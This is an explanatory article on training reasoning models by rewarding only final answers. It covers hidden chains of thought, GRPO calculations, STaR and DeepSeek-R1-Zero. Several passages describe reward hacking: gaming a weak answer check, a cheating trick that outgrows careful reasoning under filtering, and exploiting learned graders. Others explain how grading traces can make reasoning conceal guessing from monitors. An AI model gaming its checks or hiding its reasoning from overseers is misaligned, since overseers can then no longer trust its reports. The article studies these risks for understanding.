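# Training AI models on hidden reasoning: rewarding the answer without grading the chain of thought

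## What hidden reasoning is and who can see it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models that write out lengthy working before they give the user a final answer. This working is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and it is hidden reasoning when the user does not see it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw trace from their customers, who get the answer and sometimes a summary of the working.

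Developers train models to reason well largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes responses to a problem, a grader gives each response a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader can be a simple program or another AI model.

### One problem, from trace to reward

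In Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, the sample problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The working uses Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the final answer. A program can check the model's answer without the three lines above, either by comparing it with a stored 21 or by computing the divisor itself.

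A problem like this is a verifiable task, meaning that a program can check the result. Other examples are writing code that comes with tests and writing a mathematical proof in a formal language. Training on such tasks with the check as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A letter of condolence has no stored answer to compare it with, so its grader has to use some judgement.

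An answer-only reward is one where the grader checks only the final answer. It still changes the trace, because the training procedure applies the reward to the whole response, including the working. But good and bad working receive the same reward if they lead to the same answer. Suppose that in another response the model notes that 3 and 7 each divide both numbers, multiplies them to get 21, and stops. It hasn't ruled out a larger common divisor, but it receives the same reward as it would for using Euclid's algorithm.

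A worse check might only search the answer for the characters "21". A model could then collect the reward by listing every number up to 462. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the check without doing the task. The chain of thought might reveal the trick, for instance by stating the plan to list every number. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing.

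### Four possible readers

The user is the person, or the customer's software, that sends the question. Users of the big commercial models never get the raw trace.

The developer is the company that trains the model, and it can store and read whatever the model writes. (OpenAI uses the word differently. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, a "developer" is a customer who builds software on its models. Such a customer is a user in the sense meant here, and does not get the trace either.)

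A safety monitor is a system, often a second AI model, that searches traces for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI describes using such monitors during training and after release to catch cases where a model acting on a user's behalf may be doing something unsafe or that the user did not intend.

During training, the developer can give the grader either the whole response or only the answer, with the reasoning trace removed.

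A trace hidden from users may still be visible to the grader. A company could withhold every trace from its customers and still pass those traces to a grader that deducts points for what they contain. OpenAI has discovered that it accidentally showed traces to graders while training several released models. Conversely, the Chinese company DeepSeek lets users read the full trace of its R1 model, which it trained mainly with rewards for final answers.

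In the divisor problem, the user may see only "21" under either arrangement, but the difference matters a lot for the model's training. A grader that receives only the 21 puts no direct pressure on how the working looks. If the grader also receives the working and marks it down for an admitted guess, the model learns to admit guessing less often, though it may still guess just as often.

Monitors and graders can be hard to tell apart because the same program could do both jobs. The program is a monitor if it only sends its verdict to an engineer as an alert, which doesn't change the model, but it becomes a grader of the reasoning once that verdict lowers the reward.

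### OpenAI's o1 and the dispute over its motives

Hidden reasoning became a product feature on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its model o1. Customers could buy o1's answers but could not read the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to refine its chain of thought, correct its mistakes and change approach when stuck. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

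OpenAI named user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as factors in its decision, but explained only the monitoring at any length. If a trace is legible and faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer, the company can search it for signs of trouble, such as the model manipulating a user. This works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI wrote that "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". But a model without that training may write things in its trace that the company would never allow in an answer, and OpenAI did not want to show users such text.

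The first half of this argument supports leaving the trace ungraded, and only the second half supports hiding it. Monitoring doesn't require secrecy, since a developer can read a trace that users can also read. But I think hiding the trace makes it easier for a developer to leave it ungraded, because people outside the company won't complain about ugly reasoning they haven't seen, and the developer is then less tempted to train it away.

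OpenAI's promise was also limited to policy compliance and user preferences, so it did not exclude, for example, rewarding individual steps for being correct. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that it had integrated its behaviour policies into the chain of thought, teaching o1 the safety rules and how to reason about them. Some readers thought this contradicted the promise. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to recall the rules while reasoning but never penalised a trace for breaking them, though OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how to reconcile them.

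OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages but didn't list them. It tried to make up for them in part by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Some developers who build on these models were unimpressed. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, pointed out on launch day that customers pay for reasoning tokens they never see. He took OpenAI's mention of "competitive advantage" to mean that it wanted to stop other companies from training on the reasoning it had invested in. He called losing sight of how a model had handled a complex prompt "a big step backwards".

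Harsher critics suspected that OpenAI hid the reasoning mainly for commercial reasons. It could have filtered out the harmful passages and shown the rest without weakening its monitoring. The company has been fairly open about its commercial motive. Its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, wrote in early 2025 that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation" (quoted in Jackson (2025), *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*). Distillation is the training of one model on another's output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives both the risk of unaligned content and competition as reasons for hiding the reasoning.

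There is also some evidence that the worry about content is real. Anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss models and collect their traces, so hiding those traces would not keep them from competitors. Yet in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells operators not to show raw traces to end users, because the text may include harmful material or reveal the operator's private instructions. OpenAI gives up nothing by offering this advice, so it is weak evidence of how much the worry about content mattered relative to competition in the case of o1.

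### Summaries in place of traces

OpenAI showed users a model-written summary of o1's reasoning trace. It made the summaries more detailed in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning visible. An OpenAI representative told Jackson that the raw trace would stay hidden, and that an extra processing step would simplify the explanation, remove unsafe content and translate it into the user's language.

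Anthropic's arrangement in late 2026 is stricter. According to Anthropic, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a separate model writes the summary. The newest models return a summary only if the customer's software asks for it. The software still receives an encrypted copy of the full chain of thought, which it sends back with the next message so that Claude can pick up its earlier reasoning. Several recent models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. The three lines about 1071 and 462 come from Anthropic's sample output, so they are a summary.

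Customers still pay for the full trace. OpenAI writes in *Reasoning models*, its guide for programmers, that a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A sample bill in the guide lists 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them for reasoning, which leaves 162 for the customer to read. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used such token counts in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* to estimate how much a summary leaves out. The typical summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was about 590 tokens, a little under a quarter of the length of the trace.

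A summary is therefore weak evidence of what the trace contains for anyone outside the company. It is shorter than the trace, another model may have written it, and the passages a safety researcher would most like to read are among the most likely to be cut when the trace is cleaned up.

### Copying, and two ways to train on a trace

Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Traces are especially valuable for this because, as Zhang and colleagues note, training on a stronger model's traces transfers much more of its reasoning ability than training on its answers alone. The working behind the answer "21" shows a student model a method it can use on any pair of numbers, while the answer alone gives it one fact about one pair.

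In February 2026 several companies complained publicly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini output its full reasoning instead of the summary users normally get. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It reported that its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

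Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VentureBeat reported that, according to Anthropic, some of the prompts were used to generate chain-of-thought training data at scale. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress, according to Just Security. These are companies' accounts of their rivals' conduct, but they show that the fear of copying is more than a pretext. Hiding the trace is only a partial defence, however. Zhang and colleagues found that outsiders can substantially improve a smaller model's reasoning using only what a model with hidden reasoning reveals.

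In this kind of copying, a model learns to predict a saved reasoning trace token by token, including its dead ends. The model being trained can be different from the one that wrote the trace, but whoever trains it needs access to the text.

Reinforcement learning uses the tokens differently. Suppose a model writes eight responses to the divisor problem and five of them end in the correct answer, 21. Training makes all the tokens in those five responses more likely, including the working, and the tokens in the other three less likely. The model learns from its own attempts, and no person or grader has to read the working. Developers can also combine the methods by generating many traces, discarding those that end in a wrong answer and training on the rest as saved text. Withholding traces from users therefore makes it harder for a competitor to get the text, but the developer can still reinforce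 the same hidden tokens by checking only the final answer.

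## Theory: why rewarding only the answer changes the reasoning

An answer-only reward acts on the whole response, working included, and a short piece of calculus shows how it acts on each reasoning token.

### From the reward to each reasoning token

Call the prompt x, the reasoning c and the final answer a. The model writes c first and then writes a with c in view, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

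P(c, a | x) = P(c | x) × P(a | x, c)

The answer earns a reward R(a), say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training aims to raise J, the average reward over all the responses the model might write:

J = Σ P(c | x) × P(a | x, c) × R(a)

The sum runs over every possible pair of reasoning and answer. Only the two probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. To improve the model, the training procedure needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases J fastest.

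No computer can add up every possible trace. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the usual way around this, which starts from the identity ∇P = P × ∇log P. Substituting it into the sum gives an average that the developer can estimate from responses the model actually samples:

∇J = average of R(a) × ∇log P(c, a | x)

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the last factor splits into one term for each reasoning token c₁, c₂ and so on, plus a term for the answer:

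∇log P(c, a | x) = ∇log P(c₁ | x) + ∇log P(c₂ | x, c₁) + … + ∇log P(a | x, c)

The reward R(a) multiplies every term on the right, so it scales the updates for the first token of the chain of thought and for the answer by the same factor. Computing these updates requires R(a) and the tokens the model sampled, but the grader doesn't need to see c.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this formula only raises the probability of responses. Developers usually subtract a baseline b, such as the typical reward on that prompt, and use the advantage R(a) − b. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces the random variation between batches of samples but leaves the average update unchanged. Probabilities add up to 1, so ∇log P averages to zero over the model's own samples, and so does ∇log P multiplied by the constant b.

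All tokens in a response share one advantage, but training affects some more than others. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score. Training changes the chosen token's score in proportion to the advantage times 1 minus the token's probability. Once the model has written "1071 = 2 ×" in the divisor problem, "462" might have a probability of 0.99, so the advantage is multiplied by only 0.01. If the model had a 5% chance of starting to check its work and did so, the advantage is multiplied by 0.95. Training therefore acts mostly on choices the model could easily have made differently, such as which method to try and whether to stop.

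Let q(c) be the probability that trace c leads to an answer the grader accepts. With 0-or-1 rewards, training on average raises the probability of traces whose q(c) exceeds the model's overall success rate and lowers the probability of the rest, where the average is over the answers that could follow each trace. The reasoning and answer terms also adjust the same parameters, so pressure on how answers read can change how traces read, which is called spillover.

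### GRPO with numbers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular way of choosing the baseline. DeepSeek introduced it and used it to train R1. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of these answers is the baseline. GRPO subtracts the baseline from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures how much they differ.

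Suppose the model answers the divisor problem eight times and gets it right three times:

- Mean reward: 3/8 = 0.375
- Standard deviation: √(3 × 5)/8 ≈ 0.484
- Advantage of each correct response: (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29
- Advantage of each wrong response: (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that every token in a response receives that response's advantage. If a correct response has 3,000 tokens of working and five tokens of answer, all 3,005 receive +1.29. If five of the eight responses are correct instead, the two sizes swap, so correct responses receive +0.77 and incorrect ones −1.29. A success therefore counts for less, and a failure for more, on a problem the model usually solves.

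If all eight responses are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong. The model learns nothing from such a group, however much the traces differ in quality. For example, the update would be zero even if one response used Euclid's algorithm and the other seven guessed correctly.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often a group's responses are all correct or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight responses, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they estimate that 44% of groups are wasted because they are unanimous.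 A GRPO variant called DAPO discards unanimous groups and draws extra samples to replace them.

For mixed groups, Bay and Yearick prove that the update on a prompt has a simple form:

update = standard deviation × (average ∇log P of correct responses − average ∇log P of wrong responses)

Whatever the correct and wrong responses have in common cancels out, and the model moves towards whatever sets the correct ones apart. In a group of eight, some of those differences can be coincidental. If the three correct traces all happen to open with the same stock phrase, this update makes the phrase more likely, although updates from other groups will make it less likely again if it doesn't affect success.

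Dividing by the standard deviation also affects which problems count most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this inflates advantages on problems where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A lone success in eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65. The total push from that prompt is still smaller than from an even split, because the other seven responses get only −0.38 each. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the push is about 66% as strong as from an even split, if the contrast between right and wrong responses is equally large. Without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, it would be about 44% as strong. So GRPO gives very hard and very easy problems more weight than simply maximising the success rate would.

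### How careful reasoning displaces guessing

A simpler training method shows the effect on whole strategies. Suppose a model reasons carefully in 20% of its attempts and gets 90% of those right. It guesses in the other 80% and gets 25% of those right. Out of 100 attempts, 18 careful ones and 20 guesses are right, so its accuracy is 38%.

The developer now throws away the 62 failures and retrains the model to reproduce the mix of strategies in the 38 successes. Careful reasoning makes up 18/38 of those, or 47%. If each strategy stays exactly as accurate as before, the new accuracy is 0.474 × 90% + 0.526 × 25%, or about 56%. Repeating the procedure gives:

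| Rounds of filtering | Share of careful reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 38% |
| 1 | 47% | 56% |
| 2 | 76% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

Guesses made up 80% of the attempts in the first round but only 53% of the traces the developer kept, so careful reasoning gained even though most of the kept traces were lucky guesses. Each round multiplies the odds of careful reasoning over guessing by 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. Accuracy levels off at 90% because nothing in this example makes careful reasoning more accurate. Actual training can also improve the accuracy of each strategy.

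The average policy gradient update also favours careful reasoning, because at the start careful reasoning succeeds 52 percentage points more often than the model as a whole and guessing succeeds 13 points less often. An individual lucky guess still earns the full positive advantage.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, proved a version of this for a task called parity, in which the model sees a list of values, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. They first trained the model to predict text that mixed bare answers with examples that multiplied the values one at a time. The model learned the step-by-step method and used it about as often as it appeared in the training text. Otherwise it gave a bare answer, which was right half the time. Keeping only correct responses then doubles the odds of the step-by-step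 method each round, because that method is always right and a bare answer is right only half the time.

In one experiment, a quarter of the training examples included reasoning. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it did no better than chance, even after training on millions of examples. A small amount of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%, while its responses grew from one token to 50. The theorem assumes a grader that checks any reasoning the model shows but also accepts a correct answer without reasoning. Experiments that rewarded only the answer mostly gave the same result, but the method that keeps only correct responses became unstable with these rewards when the researchers made the model's sampling more random.

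### Where the first correct reasoning comes from

If the model in the example had never reasoned carefully, filtering would not have helped. Tsilivis and colleagues observed this in seven-digit multiplication. When only 10% of the examples showed the working, the model did not learn to produce it in the first stage, so reinforcement learning had no worked solutions to amplify.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof about a model that starts with only a slight tendency in the right direction. The model receives two separate chains of linked points and a starting point on one of them, and must find the last point of that chain. It can write down intermediate points along the way, but the reward depends only on whether the endpoint is right.

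They proved that training on this reward teaches the model to follow the chain link by link if enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. The learning time then grows only polynomially with the length of the chain. If every problem starts far from the end, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. This is because an untrained model on a long chain will probably jump to the other chain at some point, after which it is about equally likely to finish at either end. So its final answer gives almost no information about whether an early step was good. On a short chain, a good first step has a visible effect on the answer.

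The proof covers a simplified, single-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. The researchers also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, using systems of equations. Training only on the hardest level gave 52.9% accuracy on that level, while training on a mix of all levels gave 96.2%. A mix that stopped at two-thirds of the top difficulty still gave 91.6%. This is good evidence that easy problems matter in practice, at least for tasks built from many similar steps.

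### The trace as a hidden variable

A data set for answer-only training might contain the divisor problem and the answer 21, with no working. Many different traces could lead from one to the other. The chance of a right answer is therefore a sum over all of them:

P(correct | x) = Σ P(c | x) × q(c)

In the two-strategy example this is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38. Statisticians call c a latent variable because it affects the outcome but is missing from the data. They call the distribution of c among the successes the posterior. In the example the posterior is 47% careful reasoning and 53% guessing, the same mix as after one round of filtering. Filtering therefore moves the model to its posterior over traces.

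Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use this view to train models on problems whose answers a program can't easily check, such as written proofs. They need a reference answer, and they define q(c) as the probability that the model itself gives to that reference answer after writing trace c. The aim is to raise the logarithm of P(correct | x). Samples don't give an unbiased estimate of its gradient, because the logarithm sits outside the sum. Tang and colleagues move it inside, using a standard result called Jensen's inequality:

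log P(correct | x) ≥ average over traces of log q(c)

The right-hand side is a lower bound, so raising it raises the minimum value the left-hand side can take. For the two strategies, the left side is log 0.38, or about −0.97. The right side is 0.2 × log 0.9 + 0.8 × log 0.25, or about −1.13, which corresponds to a 32% chance instead of the actual 38%. The gap depends on how far the model's current mix of traces is from the posterior, and it closes if every trace gives the reference answer the same chance. Averaging q over several sampled traces before taking the logarithm also tightens the bound. With two traces it rises to about 34%, and with more it approaches 38%.

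The resulting update has two parts. The first adjusts the probability of the trace, using log q(c) as the reward. In this example, the reward is −0.11 for careful reasoning and −1.39 for guessing, so once a baseline is subtracted, the update makes careful reasoning more likely. The second trains the model to write the reference answer after its own trace, as in ordinary training on saved text. Neither part needs a grader for the trace or the answer.

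On mathematics problems with short answers, Tang and colleagues found the method as effective as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On proofs, it beat ordinary fine-tuning, measured by the probability the model assigned to the reference proofs. That measure doesn't establish that the model's own proofs are valid. A trace can also raise the probability of the reference text by anticipating its wording, even without a sound argument.

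### What the missing step labels cost

Answer-only training starts with very little information about which parts of a response deserve credit for its result. In many reinforcement learning problems, rewards arrive along the way, and the training procedure can credit each action with only the rewards that come after it. Shen and colleagues derive this refinement, but it doesn't help here because the only reward comes after every reasoning token.

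Suppose a response to the divisor problem makes an arithmetic slip, corrects it and ends with the correct answer, 21. In the group of eight above, every part of that response receives +1.29, including the slip. A response that calculates correctly but miscopies a digit in the final answer receives −0.77 throughout. With enough samples these errors average out, because responses with slips succeed less often than responses without them. Real training runs have limited samples, so some of the noise remains.

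Some of that noise may do lasting damage. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning. Under standard GRPO, the model gradually stopped using these words where they had been unlikely but possible, and its performance levelled off and then collapsed. The researchers attribute this to excessive penalties on these words in responses that happened to fail.

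The remedy's results support this explanation. It protects plausible low-probability words only in responses with a negative advantage, and it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 60.17%, 2.66 percentage points above earlier methods. Encouraging randomness in general brought the collapse on sooner. The words that disappeared would also show a reader where the model had doubts, and they disappeared even though no grader had marked them as wrong.

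A process reward could avoid some of this by scoring individual steps. GRPO then gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow, so tokens in the same response can have different advantages. But labelling steps is expensive, and theorists disagree less than they may seem to about how much step rewards help.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that answers alone can be nearly as informative. They consider a fixed set of N recorded attempts of H steps each, with only a total score for each attempt. The learner looks for a rule for scoring individual steps whose totals match the recorded ones. They assume that the true total is a sum of step scores and that the true scoring rule is among the candidates. The error in predicting how well a new strategy would do is then at most proportional to

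H^1.5 × √(C × log(number of candidate rules / δ) / N)

where δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new strategy visits any combination of situation and action more often than the recorded attempts did. Compared with having step scores, the learner pays only a polynomial factor in H. Theorists had feared a cost that could grow exponentially with H.

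The problem for language models is C, which measures coverage. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, so a modest set of recordings may cover most positions. A language model's situation is all the text so far, so two different traces never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing a related training method, where they note that their token-level measure of coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. That can be exponentially worse. Their theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that step labels are always necessary, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary for long traces.

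They also prove that a learner can get useful step scores from answers. The model finishes the problem many times from each point in a trace, and a step's score is the change in success rate from before the step to after it. If the model succeeds 60% of the time before writing "462 = 3 × 147 + 21" and 95% of the time afterwards, the line scores +0.35. Maximising these scores leads to the same best strategy as maximising the original reward. But a false statement that raises the success rate would also score well, so a high score doesn't show that the step is true.

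When the learner chooses its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, it can need far more of them if it sees only the final reward. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from final rewards when a related measure of coverage is small. The paper also constructs a two-step problem whose reward depends on d features. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² when the learner sees a reward for each step, but exponentially in d when it sees only the total. The problem is artificial, but it shows that final rewards are not always enough for efficient learning.

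Another group of results compares learning from saved traces with learning from saved answers. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) suppose that an unknown rule produces each next token from the text so far. The rule is deterministic, stays the same at every step and belongs to a known class of candidates. Applying it T times produces a trace, and the last token of the trace is the answer. One learner sees prompts with complete traces, another sees prompts with answers only, and both must predict answers to new prompts.

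The number of examples each learner needs depends on the richness of that class, measured by its VC dimension, D. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. The learner with answers only may need a number of examples proportional to T × D, while the learner with traces needs at most about D × log T. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, D is multiplied by 1,000 in the first case and by about 7 in the second. Learning from traces is also computationally tractable whenever there is an efficient way to find a rule that fits single-token examples, but that condition doesn't always make learning from answers alone tractable.

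Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran sharpened both results in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026). With complete traces, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T. With answers only, it can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the class. So a long hidden trace doesn't always require many more examples. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single measure of a class can predict in general when the growth will be slower than proportional.

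These results are more relevant to copying a competitor's model from saved traces than to reinforcement learning, where the model can test its own traces against the grader as often as the developer's budget allows. The learner in Joshi and colleagues' model can't test any traces of its own. Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof is the closest of the theory here to actual answer-only training. In their setting, the mix of easy and hard problems determines whether learning succeeds.

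### What the objective leaves open

J depends on the reasoning only through the answers it leads to. If two traces are equally likely to lead to an accepted answer, moving probability from one to the other leaves J unchanged. One trace could be a clear calculation and the other a string of private abbreviations, or a false story about how the model reached 21.

In the chain task studied by Ran-Milo and colleagues, a model can earn almost the full reward by moving mostly backwards and only occasionally forwards, wandering for any length of time before it reaches the right end. The reward doesn't distinguish this from walking straight there. Training still favoured the direct route, and in a test on equations that formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained Qwen model followed the efficient procedure. That preference came from the starting model, the training problems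 and the way the updates work.

In learning theory, *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) similarly distinguishes the error in reproducing a trace from the error in the final answer, and notes that guarantees for the two can differ. A model can answer reliably without reproducing the reasoning that originally produced the answers.

Rewarding only the answer can also reinforce cheating. Suppose the earlier example has a third strategy, a trick that always passes the grader without solving the problem, and the model uses it in 1% of attempts at first. Careful reasoning starts out 20 times as common but passes 90% of the time, so each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of the trick to careful reasoning by 10/9. After 29 rounds, the trick is more common than careful reasoning.

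Many developers add a term to the objective that penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting version. This helps to keep traces readable if the starting model wrote ordinary English, since private abbreviations would be a large departure. It does less to keep traces true, because the penalty depends on how much probability the starting model assigns to the text, and a model trained on human writing can assign quite a high probability to a plausible but false explanation.

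## Training experiments: how much answer-only rewards raise accuracy

The theory predicts that rewarding answers will make successful reasoning more common, but not by how much. Researchers measure this by training a model with a known reward and comparing it with the model they started from. If they change nothing else, the reward caused the difference. These experiments can't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their current models, because those companies don't publish their full recipes. Most of the models below date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores aren't current.

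### STaR: retraining on successful traces

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran an early version of the filtering procedure from the careful-reasoning example. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and thousands of questions that came with answers but no working. The loop has four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples (usually ten) and have it write reasoning and an answer for each question.
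2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, reveal the correct answer as a hint and have it write new reasoning. If this reaches the correct answer, keep it but delete the hint.
4. Retrain the original model on everything kept, then return to step 1 with the retrained model.

Without the hints, the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet solve and eventually stops improving. Zelikman and colleagues note that the training loop approximates a policy gradient in which wrong answers contribute nothing.

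The method clearly beat training the same model on bare answers:

| Accuracy in 2022 | Trained on bare answers | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options) | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR nearly matched a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained on bare answers, which scored 73.0%. On arithmetic, GPT-J initially got under 1% of two-digit sums right, and a single round with hints raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% on sums of numbers with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on bare answers.

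The loop works only if the model gets some answers right at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic. When questions have only two possible answers, many poor traces pass the filter by luck. Researchers still compare new methods with STaR. *EpiCaR* (2026) does so and notes that STaR often damages calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

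### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: no worked solutions at all

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, and described both models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

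Each prompt consisted of the same short template followed by the question. The template described a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first reasons and then gives the answer, with each part between its own pair of tags. It contained no advice about how to reason, such as checking the result or trying a second method.

The reward had two parts with equal weight:

- **Accuracy:** a program compared the final answer with a stored one, or ran the model's code against tests.
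- **Format:** the model earned a reward for putting its reasoning inside the tags.

The format reward depended on where the reasoning appeared, not on its content, so the overall reward was almost answer-only. DeepSeek's reasoning problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

Training used GRPO with 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each question, or about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek put the cost at about $202,000 in rented computing time, not including the much larger job of training the base model.

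According to the revised version of the paper, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The traces also grew longer throughout training, reaching thousands of tokens, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one trace, which DeepSeek describes as an "aha moment", the model stops to re-evaluate its work.

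At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both accuracy and length to this change. The steady growth in length before that step is better evidence that the reward itself favoured longer reasoning.

### Had the model seen it all before?

A model could score well on the AIME if its training text included the problems and their solutions. DeepSeek removed text that shared any run of ten words or symbols with the test questions, and drew its mathematics training problems from competitions held before 2023. It acknowledges that the filter can't catch paraphrases. But the finished R1 also solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, held after its training, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

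The base model may also have been trained on reasoning traces written by other models. DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI's models among the web pages it trained on, though it says it did not include them deliberately. To test whether such traces explained the gains, it applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. Traces from o1 can't explain that gain, though human-written solutions in the training text may well have helped.

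The gains depended heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced longer, more repetitive responses but no meaningful improvement on the AIME. DeepSeek got substantial gains only when it moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters. The Qwen result suggests that specialised mathematical training can partly make up for small size.

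### Why DeepSeek avoided learned graders

DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model, a neural network trained to score responses, for R1-Zero because it had found that models learn to exploit these reward models during long training runs. Retraining the reward model to fix its flaws takes more computing power and complicates the process.

When DeepSeek later used a learned grader to make responses more helpful, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning.

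Grading individual steps was also tried but abandoned, because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step was correct. A learned grader of steps could also be exploited.

Learned graders can work when they are trained alongside the model. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) rewarded such a grader for telling the model's answers from an expert's. On a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, this method nearly matched training with a program that checks the answer. Because the grader keeps learning as the model changes, DeepSeek's objection applies less strongly to it than to graders that stay fixed.

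### Turning successful traces into training data

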